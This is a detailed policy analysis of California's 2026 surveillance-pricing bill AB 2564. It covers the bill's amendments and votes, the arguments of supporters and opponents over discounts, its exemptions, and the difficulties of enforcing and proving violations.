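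### What Ward kept and what he changed

Ward based AB 2564 roughly on the version of AB 446 that the Assembly had passed, before the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to grocery stores. He kept the ban on customized prices based on personal information collected through "electronic surveillance technology", along with the four main exemptions for cost differences, published discounts, broad groups such as teachers, and loyalty programs. A retailer could also offer a special price to someone who was canceling a membership.

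The new bill applied only to retailers, meaning sellers of physical goods. This excluded hotels, rides and tutoring, which supplied most of the supporters' own examples. The Assembly Judiciary Committee thought the limit might make little difference because it wrongly assumed that anyone who sets a price is a retailer of some kind. In June, Ward was still using a hotel example, telling senators that a San Franciscan might pay more than someone in Phoenix for the same room in Miami. His bill would not have prevented that.

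When AB 446 left the Assembly, it let any affected consumer sue for up to $12,500 per violation. AB 2564 kept the amount but let only public prosecutors seek it. Consumers could ask a court to order a retailer to stop, and could recover their legal fees if they won. Ward had already made this concession in July 2025. By the Judiciary Committee's reading, a retailer that used a shopper's data to change the prices of five products in one purchase would commit five violations and face up to $62,500 in penalties. The maximum tripled for intentional violations, as in AB 446.

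In April the Judiciary Committee rewrote the list of officials who could sue and dropped district attorneys from it. The new list named only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels, though the rewrite supposedly didn't change the list's effect. District attorneys had brought the case that Target settled for $5 million in 2022.

The other change concerned random prices. The February definition of surveillance pricing excluded discounts for departing members and, in a clause beginning "but does not include", random variations in online prices. The "but" makes sense only without the "not", which was probably a drafting mistake. Ward removed the "not" on 23 March, and the ban then covered tests like Instacart's.

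### The votes and the coalitions

| Date | Vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 April | Assembly Judiciary | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 14 May | Assembly Appropriations | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 27 May | Full Assembly | 42 | 21 | 17 |
| 22 June | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies and Consumer Protection | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The bill had less support in the Assembly than its committee votes suggested. On the floor on 27 May, it won five fewer votes than AB 446 had a year earlier, and only one more than it needed. The committee roll calls in the California State Assembly's *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026) show that six of the 17 members who did not vote that day had voted for the bill in committee that spring: Calderon, Irwin, Krell, McKinnor, Papan and Solache. The floor roll call doesn't show whether they were absent or chose not to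 take a side. The Assembly would have to approve any changes the Senate made, and Ward had almost no votes to spare there.

By mid-April, 43 organizations had registered support, including unions, privacy groups, and groups that work with low-income Californians. The 17 registered opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the grocers' and retailers' associations, and the technology industry groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. By the end of August, the Senate's floor analysis listed about 50 opponents, more than half of them local chambers of commerce.

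The sponsors had also changed by August. The California Federation of Labor Unions had become a sponsor, and Consumer Watchdog, which had sponsored both of Ward's bills, was listed only as a supporter. The grocery workers' union council that co-sponsored AB 446 was not listed as either. The official record includes no explanation for these changes.

### The spoiling strawberries

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition restated its main complaint about AB 446 as a three-step test. It argued that any price difference, even a discount, would first be treated as surveillance pricing, and that the retailer would then have to prove that the difference fit an exemption and met the exemption's conditions.

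The Chamber illustrated this effect with the example of a grocer whose strawberries are about to spoil. The grocer would like to mark them down and sell them that evening, but each sale might bring a penalty of up to $12,500. Forty sales would risk up to $500,000 in penalties for perhaps $100 worth of fruit, so the grocer throws the strawberries away.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee agreed that a grocer who did face such a penalty might do exactly that. But it answered that the markdown is not surveillance pricing, because it depends on the age of the strawberries rather than on anybody's data. The coalition was wrong to assume that the ban covered the markdown. The ban applied to customized prices based on personal information, and a new shelf sticker shows every shopper the same price, so the grocer wouldn't need an exemption.

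The example becomes harder if the grocer uses an app to send the markdown only to customers who bought strawberries last month. The price now depends on purchase history, so the store does need an exemption, and the coalition's second and third steps apply. It could probably get one by publishing the rule on its website and honoring it for everyone who qualified. But if software uses everything the store knows about its customers to pick the 500 who are least likely to buy strawberries at full price, the store has no simple rule to publish. The bill would have banned that discount, which would have been a real loss for those 500 people.

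The committee also tried to calm fears of lawsuits by arguing that overworked public prosecutors would probably sue only over egregious violations that they expected to prove. This should reassure honest grocers, but it also suggests that prosecutors would seldom have used the law. The committee did not fully address the Chamber's worry about lawyers sending "shakedown demand letters", because consumers could still sue for a court order and legal fees.

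On 24 June Ward amended the bill to exempt discounts that are publicly available and automatically applied to all relevant purchases, which resolved the original strawberry case. He also exempted licensed car dealers that disclose a total price.

### Vague terms, bought data and the privacy act

The coalition complained that the bill gave examples of "electronic surveillance technology", such as cameras and device tracking, without defining the term. It compared this to defining "pets" as including dogs and cats and leaving readers to wonder about fish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found the wording clear and said it had to stay neutral about technology to remain useful as technology changed. The Judiciary Committee added that lists of examples are common in statutes.

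The bill described the tools as able to gather personal information about a consumer's behavior, characteristics or location. Almost every website, app and loyalty card fits this description, so a retailer could probably assume, nearly always correctly, that its data was covered. The phrase excluded hardly any of a modern store's customer data, except perhaps what people write on paper forms. Ward dropped the phrase in August.

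The coalition had a stronger objection about data that retailers buy. A retailer might pay a broker for information to check whether someone qualifies for a discount, without knowing that the broker had collected it through tracking. The ban expressly covered data acquired from a third party, and only the tripled penalty, not the basic one, depended on what the retailer knew or intended. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2564 (Ward)* (2026) recorded the objection without answering it, as did the Judiciary Committee.

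The coalition's example may not be the best one, because a retailer that checks whether a customer is a teacher could use the exemption for broad groups. But the coalition reads the text correctly. Excusing retailers that don't know where their data comes from would give them a good reason not to ask. A penalty limited to retailers that knew or should have known might have dealt with both concerns.

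Opponents also argued, as they had in 2025, that the bill contradicted the CCPA by adding new disclosure and consent requirements and new limits on data. The Assembly committees replied that the act sets minimum protections and does not rule out stronger ones. Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that amended the act, allows the Legislature to make further changes to it by majority vote if they advance the purpose of protecting consumers' privacy. In any case, AB 2564 put a separate rule in another part of the Civil Code and did not amend the act.

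AB 2564 would have banned some price differences that the CCPA allows, but a retailer could have obeyed both laws by following the stricter one. None of the objections that the committees recorded describes a contradiction, in which one law requires something the other forbids. CalChamber's *Setting the Record Straight on AB 2564* (2026), published in August, states the objection more carefully, as a complaint about "a parallel set of pricing rules" on top of existing law. That complaint is fair, because a loyalty program already has to disclose its terms and get consent under the CCPA, and it would have had to check those terms against a second statute.

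CalChamber also cited Attorney General Bonta's January sweep as a sign that existing law covers surveillance pricing. But Bonta's legal theory, as the law firm Baker McKenzie describes it, applies to pricing without proper disclosure. AB 2564 would have banned surveillance pricing even when a business disclosed it, unless the price was a discount that fit an exemption.

### Price cuts and price increases

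Most of the debate was about discounts. Chamber of Progress objected that the bill treated using someone's data to lower a price the same as using it to raise one. A grocer that used purchase history to send a family a coupon would be treated just like a company that used browsing history to inflate a price. The privacy committee did not dispute this, writing that the ban would apply "regardless of whether the adjustment increases or decreases the price."

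Chamber of Progress gave examples of discounts that would be lost, such as $2 off the cereal a family buys every week or 10% off a pair of shoes left in an online cart. It also said digital coupons save the average household $1,465 a year. That figure covers all digital coupons, including those anyone can use, so it is little help in estimating how much the bill would have cost.

Under AB 2564, a retailer could use data to offer a lower price if it published who could get that price and gave it to everyone who qualified. The bill therefore threatened mainly the discounts that work only when most people don't know about them. Both sides exaggerated its effect. A coalition letter in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Coalition Supporting Strong California Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) claimed that the bill "does not restrict businesses from offering lower prices". In June,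 a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Surveillance Pricing Update* (2026), claimed that it "does not preserve discounts for consumers".

Christopher Cabaldon, who chaired the Senate privacy committee, defended those discounts when the committee heard the bill on 22 June, and he made the opponents' case better than they had. The news organization CalMatters has a transcript of the full exchange.

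He started from the idea that privacy means control over one's data, including the choice to trade it for something. The bill would let the store keep all its data about a shopper, he said, and if discounts disappeared, only the shopper would be unable to benefit from that data. He also liked the small tricks that neighbors share, such as putting a sweater in an online cart and waiting a day to see whether the store offers 10% off. He argued that such tricks give people some sense of control in an economy that feels rigged.

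Publishing the rule for a discount could defeat its purpose. If a store had to announce that anyone who waits a day gets 20% off, influencers and shopping bots would spread the news and soon everyone would wait. The store could no longer treat waiting as a sign that a customer was reluctant to pay, so it would end the discount. Cabaldon also doubted that anyone would read a list of 1,000 offers from the supermarket chain Raley's before shopping.

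This is a good argument against the disclosure rule, but it is also an admission that the sweater is cheap for people who know the trick because other customers don't know it and pay full price. Cabaldon defended that kind of price difference using diapers as an example. He said Bill Gates wouldn't care what they cost, while some people in Cabaldon's district might buy them only at a discount, which the store couldn't afford to give everyone. That defense works if the data identifies people who can't afford diapers, but it is much weaker if the data identifies those who need them right away.

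Senator Jerry McNerney used the diaper example to argue the opposite. He said a store that knows a single mother needs diapers might use a discount to bring her in, then recover the money through higher prices on other things. That can happen, but a store can do the same with an advertised sale and no surveillance.

The Chamber of Commerce wanted a simpler law and said that throughout 2025 it had offered amendments to protect existing discounts but ban using a consumer's personal information to raise a price. It also said that none of its members targeted price increases at people based on protected characteristics, which is a narrower claim than saying that none of them used personal data to raise a price.

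At the hearing Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports explained why supporters didn't accept this. He said nobody gets an email asking whether they would like to pay 25% more for something. Instead, stores give shoppers different discounts, which he called personalized pricing "just in reverse". In his example, a store sets the price at $50, then gives him 10% off and a more desperate shopper 5% off, so he pays $45 and the other shopper pays $47.50. The other shopper pays more because of personal data, but a law against increases would not apply because neither pays more than the list price.

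As with the thermometer coupon, whether the desperate shopper lost out depends on what the store would have charged everyone without the discounts. A law against price increases would have to define that normal price. Ward had already tried to define it in AB 446, as the "standard price", and dropped it.

Brookman asked for something milder than a ban. He said he belonged to several loyalty programs and didn't object to 25% off Cheerios, but if another member of the same program got 50% off the same box at the same time, he wanted some transparency about why.

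Senator Brian Jones, the committee's vice chair, asked why Ward wouldn't accept amendments to protect loyalty programs. Ward read him the bill's exemption for such programs and said that any suggestion he had ignored them was "flat-out false". The exemption had been there from the start, as Ward said, but it covered only programs that offered every qualifying member the same published deal, and Jones's question was about programs that don't. Ward also said that Maryland's new law had left open the loophole Brookman described, and that Connecticut's was closer to what he wanted.

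He told the senators that the bill applied only when four conditions were met: the retailer customized the price of a good, the price was for a specific consumer or group, the retailer used personal information to set it, and that information came from electronic surveillance. This summarized the main ban but left out random price variation, which the bill banned even when a retailer used no personal information.

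Cabaldon wanted to stop practices such as a Target store using a camera to detect a customer's pink jacket during Pride and adding 10% to the price of swimsuits. He thought the bill should be closer to a ban on price increases than to a ban on every discount outside a loyalty club, though he did not insist that it cover only increases. Ward promised to narrow the disclosure rule.

Cabaldon said he supported moving the bill out of committee but didn't vote on it. Neither did Thomas Umberg, according to the Senate Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2026). Umberg had voted for AB 446 in the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. AB 2564 passed with five votes, a bare majority of the nine members.

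### The missing penalty section

The bill was next supposed to go to the Senate Judiciary Committee. On 24 June, two days after the hearing, Ward amended it again, removing the penalties.

The official documents leave little doubt that the Senate removed the bill's enforcement provisions. The 24 June version strikes out section 7204, which contained both the civil penalties and the consumer's right to sue. The 17 August version, which marks every change from the June one, has no penalty section, not even a crossed-out one. The Assembly's final analysis begins its list of the Senate's amendments with "Remove enforcement from the bill". In early September, the bill-tracking site GovBuddy still reported that prosecutors could seek penalties, although the copy of the bill directly below that statement did not allow them to.

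Supporters had endorsed a stronger version of the bill. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) wrote to Cabaldon in support on 10 June, the bill still allowed prosecutors to seek penalties and consumers to sue.

Even without a penalty section, prosecutors could probably have enforced the ban against retailers through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, much as they would have under Wahab's SB 259. But they would have lost the $12,500 penalty, the tripling for intentional violations and the power to take the revenue. Consumers would have lost Section 7204, which would have let any of them ask for an order to stop the practice. The Unfair Competition Law requires them to show that they lost money, which is hard for someone who can't see what other people paid.

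On 25 June the Senate Judiciary Committee postponed its hearing on AB 2564, and the Senate withdrew the bill from the committee and sent it toward the floor. LegiScan records no Senate Judiciary vote on the bill, which never went to Senate Appropriations. By 29 June it was waiting for a final Senate vote, and it was still waiting through July.

The amendment almost certainly explains why, because only bills that would cost the state money have to go to a fiscal committee. In the spring, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations had found two possible costs, both of unknown but potentially significant size. The Department of Justice would have to investigate retailers' pricing systems and sue over violations, and the courts would have to hear the cases, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour. Both costs came from enforcement, so neither remained once Ward removed the enforcement section, and the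 later versions state that the bill does not need a fiscal committee. On 22 June, Cabaldon was still talking about what he wanted fixed by the time the bill reached a floor vote or "Approps".

No source says why Ward removed the penalties. It is natural to infer that he wanted to avoid Senate Appropriations, because he had publicly blamed it in 2025 for weakening AB 446, and in 2026 the state expected large budget deficits, which give a fiscal committee an easy reason to stop a bill. But opponents had also been attacking the penalties since March, and the bill had just narrowly passed a committee whose chair wouldn't vote for it, so Ward may have hoped that a bill without penalties would worry fewer senators. The Senate Judiciary Committee may also have asked for the change. The official history calls the changes "author's amendments", which means that Ward offered them, though not necessarily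 willingly.

The strawberry grocer no longer risked a $12,500 penalty per sale, but the Chamber of Commerce, the grocers and the retailers all remained opposed.

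## The August 2026 text: what it would have banned and allowed

Ward amended AB 2564 twice more in August. The 17 August amendments redefined surveillance pricing. The 21 August amendments, made on the last day for floor amendments, deleted one of the bill's main terms and let retailers keep more kinds of discount. The Senate passed this version on 31 August. Its basic rule is one short sentence forbidding retailers to engage in surveillance pricing, so what it would have banned depends almost entirely on the definitions and exemptions.

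### Which sellers and which goods

The bill took its definition of "retailer" from California's sales-tax law, which covers anyone who sells tangible property at retail. On 17 August Ward added a definition of "goods" from an existing consumer-protection statute, which limits the word to tangible things people buy or lease mainly for personal, family or household use. This definition covers thermometers, sofas and eggs, but not hotel rooms, taxi rides, tutoring courses or printer paper that a company buys for its office.

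Until the end, both sides wrongly described the ban as covering services. Ward's statement in the Senate's floor analysis of 31 August still promised to stop different prices for "the same product or service". The Chamber of Commerce's coalition also quoted the ban as covering "a good or service", which Senate staff corrected in a footnote. In June, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that surveillance pricing burdens vulnerable groups, giving test preparation, dating services and rides home as its three examples. The bill would not have covered any of these, or the hotel searches that lawmakers often cited.

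A seller could also have used the distinction between goods and services to avoid the ban. Suppose a grocery app charged everyone $4 for eggs but used each shopper's data to set the delivery fee. The bill did not mention fees, and the app's operator could have argued that the price of the good was the same for everyone and that the fee paid for a service.

The ban would not have applied to car dealers as long as they told the buyer the total price. Ward had added this exemption in June, and in August he moved it into the definition of "retailer". A dealer who stated the total could therefore have used anything they knew about the buyer to set that price, even though a car is the most expensive good many households ever buy.

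### The two conditions for a customized price

The main ban applied to a customized price for a specific consumer or group if the retailer based it at least partly on personal information and determined it at least partly with technology that uses "statistical modeling, data analytics, artificial intelligence, or other data processing techniques".

The condition about technology entered the bill on 17 August. It mentions AI, but a retailer could have broken the law without using any, because "other data processing techniques" is broad enough to cover a simple rule like Staples's, which lowered prices near a competitor's store. The condition mainly exempts prices that people decide themselves. A clerk who reads a customer's past orders on a tablet and then decides on a price would have violated the June version, but probably not this one.

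Four days later Ward deleted every reference to "electronic surveillance technology", a phrase that had limited the ban to information that retailers or data brokers collected with such technology. The Orange County Business Council (2026), which opposed the bill, complained that the deletion "does not materially narrow the bill". Removing a condition cannot narrow a ban, and this deletion widened it slightly, to include information that a shopper wrote on a paper form or told a cashier, if the retailer fed it into pricing software. The deletion changed almost nothing for online stores, since the old phrase already covered nearly all their data.

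The deletion settled two earlier arguments. Opponents could no longer object that the phrase was undefined. A retailer that bought data no longer had to ask how the broker had collected it, but also could not defend itself by saying it didn't know.

On the day of the vote, the Senate's analysis still included the complaint about the undefined phrase, even though the phrase had been deleted. The opening summary of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the concurrence vote also still used the phrase to define the ban, although a list further down mentioned the deletion.

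The bill never defined "customized price", so it was unclear how it would apply to chains that charge different prices in different towns. An online grocer might ask for a shopper's ZIP code and show the prices at the nearest store. Because the ZIP code is information about the shopper and software uses it to look up the price, a strict reading would ban local prices unless they reflected only differences in cost. A court might well have decided that such a price is set for the store and is not customized for anyone. Target's old app would have been harder to defend because it changed the price of the same product for the same person when their phone entered the store.

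### Random variation

A separate clause would have banned "random variations in prices to different consumers" online, whether or not the retailer used personal information or AI. Instacart's tests would have fallen under this ban even if the company's account of them was entirely accurate. But the ban applied only to retailers, so a prosecutor would first have had to establish whether the retailer was Instacart or the grocer whose products it was selling. Grocers could still have tested prices by charging different amounts at different stores.

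All the bill's discount exemptions were for a "customized discounted price", which the bill defined as one based at least partly on personal information. A purely random discount uses no personal information, so it could not qualify for an exemption.

Many shopping websites invite visitors to spin a wheel for 5%, 10% or 20% off. Under the August text, that would have been an illegal random variation. If the site asked for an email address first, it could have argued that the wheel was a promotional event open to everyone, with the same chance for all players. A store would therefore have had a better defense if it collected more personal data, which is strange for a bill about the misuse of that data.

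### Sales, costs and auctions

The bill excluded ordinary sales from the definition of surveillance pricing. A "sale price" had to be below the market price, open to the public on the same terms, set without personal information and applied automatically. Retailers could also charge different prices when the difference came only from the cost of serving different customers.

The text also excluded price differences based solely on "the costs arising from" an auction or negotiation. Read literally, this protects a seller that passes on the expense of running an auction, but not one that accepts the highest bid. Ward probably meant to exclude the prices that result from bidding or bargaining. The wording matters little for auctions, where bidders set the price themselves. It could matter for a furniture store whose chatbot haggles with customers and can see what each has bought before. The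 store would want to call the result a negotiated price, but the exclusion covers only differences in cost.

The phrase "bona fide market price" mattered more, because every discounted price the bill allowed had to be below it. The market price also had to be "widely available and publicly disclosed". This would have let prosecutors challenge a seller who listed the thermometer at $30 and sent a $10 coupon to everyone except the late-night father. If hardly anyone paid $30, a prosecutor could argue that it was not a genuine market price, so $20 was not a discount and none of the discount exemptions applied.

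That argument was the bill's only check on inflated list prices, and it would have been difficult to use. The bill did not specify how many people had to pay a price, or for how long, before it became the market price. It also did not specify whether the market meant one store or all its competitors.

### Discounts based on one fact

The 17 August version let stores offer discounts on items that shoppers had left in their online carts. On 21 August Ward rewrote this exemption and added four similar ones. A retailer could now base a discount on any one of these facts:

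- The shopper used to belong to the retailer's membership or rewards program, or subscribed to something it sells.
- The shopper bought a similar or related product from the retailer.
- The shopper saved the item on the retailer's website.
- The shopper is visiting the website or app for the first time.
- The shopper left the item in an online cart.

The retailer had to be able to show that the discount depended only on that fact and that everyone in the same position got the same terms. It could not combine the fact with other personal information to decide who got the discount or how large it was.

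None of these five exemptions required the retailer to publish its offer, which met much of Senator Cabaldon's June objection that publishing a discount can destroy it. A store could have sent an unpublished 10% discount to everyone who left a certain sweater in a cart, and neighbors could have kept telling each other how to get it.

A strict reading of the rule against combining data might have stopped the store from looking up the shopper's email address to send the code. Senate staff wrote that Ward did not intend this, and that a retailer could use contact details to deliver an offer if it did not otherwise use them in the offer. Ward did not write this exception into the bill, but a court could have considered the staff's note.

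Chamber of Progress gave the Assembly an example of what these exemptions left out. A small pasta-sauce company can afford only a limited number of coupons, so a grocer sends them to people who regularly buy pasta, like to try new brands and choose foods with similar ingredients. Under the August text, the grocer could have sent the coupon to everyone who had recently bought pasta, but could not have used the other signals to choose the most promising buyers among them. The company would have had to spread the same budget over more people, so each coupon would have been worth less. This would have hurt new, unknown brands the most.

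In another of the group's examples, a pet store notices that a regular customer has missed several purchases and offers $4 off to win the customer back. The purchase-history exemption would not have covered this offer unless the store also gave $4 off to customers who had never stopped buying the food. The same rule would have banned the FTC staff's hypothetical pharmacy from sending discount codes only to infrequent buyers. Both stores give a discount to people who might not buy and charge loyal customers full price, though the pet store's offer seems kinder.

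Some of Chamber of Progress's letter was out of date by the time the Assembly's analysis reprinted it. The group praised the exemption for abandoned carts and said that personalized deals for new customers remained banned, which suggests it was responding to the 17 August text. Four days later, Ward amended the bill to allow a discount for first-time visitors, as long as all of them got it. The group was still right that personalized deals were banned for lapsed customers who had never joined or subscribed to anything.

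The exemption for departing customers had none of these conditions. A retailer could have offered a customized discount to anyone trying to cancel a subscription or membership, using everything it knew about that person. Software could have estimated the smallest discount that would make each customer stay, which is the kind of calculation the bill was meant to stop.

### Loyalty programs, groups and credit

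Ward kept the exemptions for loyalty programs, broad groups such as teachers, and offers that anyone could qualify for, such as by joining a mailing list. He added veterans to the examples of broad groups. These discounts still had to be available on equal terms to everyone who met the published criteria, but the August amendments made the criteria easier to publish. A retailer could post the terms of a store-only offer in its stores instead of online, and it could put the terms of a loyalty offer behind the program's login page. It did not have to list discounts from an independent promotional service, such as a cash-back site, if it neither advertised them nor helped set them.

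These exemptions had no rule against combining data. In principle, a grocer could have used a hundred facts about each member to award coupons, as long as it published the criteria. The bill required those criteria to be clear and conspicuous, which a rule such as "members with a loyalty score below 40" probably would not have been if members couldn't see or calculate the score. But on 17 August Ward removed a sentence that would have given better protection against such a rule. It had applied to offers open to anyone and required terms that an ordinary consumer would notice and understand.

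Retailers could also rely on credit reports when they set the terms of a loan or refused a customer. The exemption begins with "setting a price or specific terms to extend credit", which most naturally refers to the price of the credit, such as the interest rate on a store card. A retailer might have argued that it also covered the price of the goods themselves.

The ban still covered price cuts as well as increases, as CalChamber had complained in early August, but by 21 August the exemptions treated the two differently. Retailers could use personal data to lower a price for many reasons, though no exemption outside credit let them use it to charge someone more than the market price. Chamber of Progress still wanted the bill to allow all personalized discounts, which would have included the $10 coupon that every shopper but the father receives.

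### Seven cases

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A store's software charges a father more for a thermometer after his late-night searches | Banned | His searches are personal information, and no exemption allows the increase |
| A store emails 10% off to everyone who left the same sweater in an online cart | Allowed | The discount depends on one permitted fact and is the same for everyone |
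| The store withholds that code from shoppers it expects to buy anyway | Banned | It uses other data and treats people with the same sweater differently |
| A grocer's app shows shoppers different egg prices by chance | Banned | The price varies at random online |
| AI chooses a different coupon for each member of a loyalty program | Usually banned | Members do not get equal terms under a published rule |
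| A website charges more for a hotel room because of the visitor's location | Not covered | A hotel room is not a good |
| A store raises the price of fans for everyone during a heat wave | Allowed | The price does not depend on who is buying |

The loyalty coupon is the least certain of these. A grocer could have used AI to find that cereal buyers respond well to milk coupons, then sent the same milk coupon to everyone who had recently bought cereal. The purchase-history exemption would probably have applied, because AI would have designed the offer without choosing individual shoppers. The home-decor retailer's system, which used 61 measures to choose each customer's discount, would not have qualified for the exemption.

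The heat-wave price is dynamic pricing, which the bill did not restrict. But if the store's app raised the price only for shoppers whose phones were in the hottest towns, the app would be using their locations, and the store would have to show that the increase reflected only its costs.

The bill also would not have banned steering. A store could have shown the father its most expensive thermometers first, as long as it charged everyone the same price for each one.

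### Enforcing a ban without its own penalties

Ward had removed the bill's penalties and right to sue in June, so anyone enforcing the ban would probably have used the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on a company's violation of another statute. California courts generally allow such claims even when the other statute gives nobody a right to sue, unless the Legislature has ruled them out. A clause that Ward added to AB 2564 on 21 August instead preserved consumers' rights and remedies under all other laws.

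Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, a fifth of the maximum in the bill's deleted penalty section. They can also ask a court to stop the practice and order the company to return money to customers. District attorneys could also have brought cases, although the April amendments had left them off the bill's own list of enforcers.

The Legislature can weaken this route. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said in its statement *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026) that lawmakers "gutted the reach" of the Unfair Competition Law in late amendments to an antitrust bill that passed the same week. The complaint was about antitrust enforcement, so it may not apply to pricing cases.

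Other laws would have helped in narrower situations. A store that advertised a false list price could have faced a false-advertising claim. The state's ban on secret rebates requires harm to a competitor, so it would not have helped shoppers. A shopper's consent might defeat Attorney General Bonta's argument that the CCPA forbids unexpected uses of data. Under AB 2564, by contrast, any waiver of the ban would have been void, so a store could not have escaped it by hiding an agreement in its terms of service.

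Enforcement would still have cost the state money. In April, the Assembly's fiscal analysis listed "algorithmic review" among the expenses of bringing cases. By August, the Legislature had classified the bill as having no fiscal effect, but a prosecutor suing under the Unfair Competition Law would have had to do much the same work.

The August text created no new right to sue and did not require stores to tell anyone that a price was personalized. It therefore gave shoppers little power of their own, though Consumer Watchdog later wrote that the bill would have "empowered shoppers".

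### Proving what an algorithm did

Suppose the father suspects that his $30 thermometer cost other people $20. He would have to show that the store offered others a different price, that it based his price partly on personal information, and that it used some form of data processing. The data processing is easy to show for anything sold online. To show that others were offered a different price, he would have to find another shopper who looked at the same thermometer at about the same time.

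The father would have the most trouble proving that the store used his personal information. He could use the CCPA to request the data the store holds about him, including his searches, but that would not show whether its pricing software used the data. Senate privacy committee staff observed that companies usually treat their pricing algorithms as trade secrets, so he would probably have to sue before he could see how the software worked. The Attorney General, by contrast, can subpoena records before filing a case.

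An expert with access to the software could test it by entering the father's original data, confirming that the price comes out at $30, and then running it again without his searches. A drop to $20 would show that the searches mattered, but if the price stays at $30, the store may still have used personal information, because something else in his profile, such as a recent purchase of infant formula, could have produced the same price. The expert would therefore need to remove everything about him at once, leaving only facts such as the product, the date and the stock. The test works only if the store has kept the version of the software that set his price. Retailers update these systems often, and the bill did not require them to keep old versions or records of the prices they had shown.

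The ban on random variation would have made online cases much easier to prove. If two people see different prices for the same thermometer on the same website at the same moment, the most likely causes are personal data and chance, and the bill would have banned prices based on either. A prosecutor could have argued that the store broke the law either way, leaving the store to point to a lawful explanation, such as a difference in delivery costs. The screenshots from the Instacart investigation would have been strong evidence, although they could not show why the prices differed.

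Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff would also have had to show a loss of money or property. If the store raised the father's price from $20 to $30 because of his searches, he could claim the extra $10, but only if he had paid it.

The father has a weaker case if the store lists the thermometer at $30 and sends everyone else a $10 coupon. The illegal customized prices are then the ones the other shoppers paid, and those shoppers saved money, while he paid the public price. He could argue that a lawful coupon would have gone to him too, but the store could answer that it might lawfully have sent no coupons. Public prosecutors would probably have had to do almost all the enforcement against selective discounts, which supporters expected to be the most common form of surveillance pricing.

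## August 2026: the push, the Senate vote and the missing Assembly vote

At the start of August 2026, AB 2564 still needed a vote in the Senate, where it had been waiting since late June, and another in the Assembly to accept the Senate's changes. Ward's side and the business groups lobbied hard all month, but only the Senate voted.

### The August campaign

On 5 August CalChamber, the state Chamber of Commerce, published a list of four "myths" about the bill. It fairly corrected the first, that AB 2564 would stop only higher prices. Two others were about existing privacy law and what other states had done.

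The remaining claim that CalChamber called a myth was that the bill fully protected loyalty programs and other common discounts. The bill then required retailers to post the terms of their discounts online, and CalChamber's most practical point was that a small shop might have no website, or nobody with time to keep the list up to date. Ward's amendments later that month let shops post the terms of store-only offers in the store, which solved the problem of having no website but not the extra work. CalChamber again asked for a bill limited to price increases.

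The next day, CBS News reported that Ward was making his final push. In a Los Angeles Times column, *'Surveillance pricing' is legal gouging. Legislators don't seem to care*, Chabria (2026) described him trying to win over colleagues one at a time while elected officials seemed "lukewarm". Ward told Chabria that "millions, if not billions, of dollars in inflated profit" were at stake. He gave no source for this, and nobody has measured how much retailers earn from surveillance pricing. Chabria also assured readers that no one would take away their coupons, which was true of coupons anyone could use but not of many personalized ones.

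Public opinion seemed to favor Ward. In a poll by GBAO Strategies, 68% of Americans worried that surveillance pricing would raise grocery costs, and only 5% thought companies used it to lower them, according to Novak. The United Food and Commercial Workers, a union that opposes the practice, distributed the poll, which is a reason for some caution about the numbers. They also don't measure how people would feel about losing a personal discount, a loss opponents kept warning legislators about.

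Ward amended the bill on 17 and 21 August, mainly to redefine surveillance pricing and allow more discounts. In a CalMatters column on 21 August, *California's clashes over business regulation rage on as legislative session nears end*, Walters (2026) wrote that both sides were applying "maximum pressure". He saw the bill as another round in a permanent fight that sets business against unions, consumer advocates, environmentalists and personal injury lawyers. The bill's supporters partly fit this description, since they included the state labor federation and Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group. But the lawyers had less to gain by August, because in June Ward had deleted the consumer's right to sue.

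### How much did the two sides spend?

No reliable figure for spending on AB 2564 has come to light. Chabria wrote that lobbyists for big retailers and data brokers were spending, but gave no amount.

California's disclosure rules make it hard to work out the amount spent lobbying on AB 2564. Organizations that employ lobbyists must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but they don't have to split the total between bills. CalChamber and the labor federation both lobby on many bills every year, so even their exact totals would reveal little about spending on this one.

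There is even less information about advertising. After the bill died, Consumer Watchdog complained of paid ads and misleading opinion pieces, but it was describing the 2025 campaign against AB 446 and did not say what the ads cost. Business groups may well have outspent the bill's supporters in 2026, but no published numbers prove it.

### The Senate debate

The Senate voted on 31 August, although it could have voted a week earlier. California lawmakers must publish a bill's final text at least 72 hours before voting on it, and Ward last amended AB 2564 on 21 August. Another Assembly bill amended that day, AB 605 on refinery jobs, passed the Senate on 28 August, according to the California State Assembly's list of bills awaiting concurrence. No source explains why AB 2564 took longer. Its supporters may have needed the extra days to find votes, since it received 22, only one more than it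 needed.

LegiScan lists Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, as presenting the bill for Ward. Catherine Blakespear, who told the story of the late-night father, acknowledged that most of the opposition was about discounts. She answered that companies had offered discounts, sales and coupons "for most of modern history without surveillance pricing". She said the bill would still allow these but would stop companies from using bought or collected information to set customized prices.

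This is a good reply to the claim that the bill would end sales and coupons, but not to the objection that some discounts make sense for a store only if it can choose who gets them.

Chris Cabaldon's privacy committee had passed the bill in June without his vote. He said he supported regulating surveillance pricing, but that AB 2564 "erases the ability of small and medium-sized retailers to offer discounts", according to Consumer Watchdog.

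Taken literally, that was wrong, because small shops could use the discount exemptions too. But Cabaldon had a point about size. The CCPA covers only businesses that are large or deal heavily in personal data, whereas AB 2564 covered retail sellers of goods of any size. A store that had never been subject to the CCPA would have had to learn which facts about a customer it could use for a discount and which it could not combine.

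Justin Kloczko argued in Consumer Watchdog's response that small businesses had little to fear because surveillance pricing suits large companies with plenty of data and sophisticated software. This is probably true of a corner shop, but it is less convincing for a small online store, which can rent marketing software that chooses which customers get an offer.

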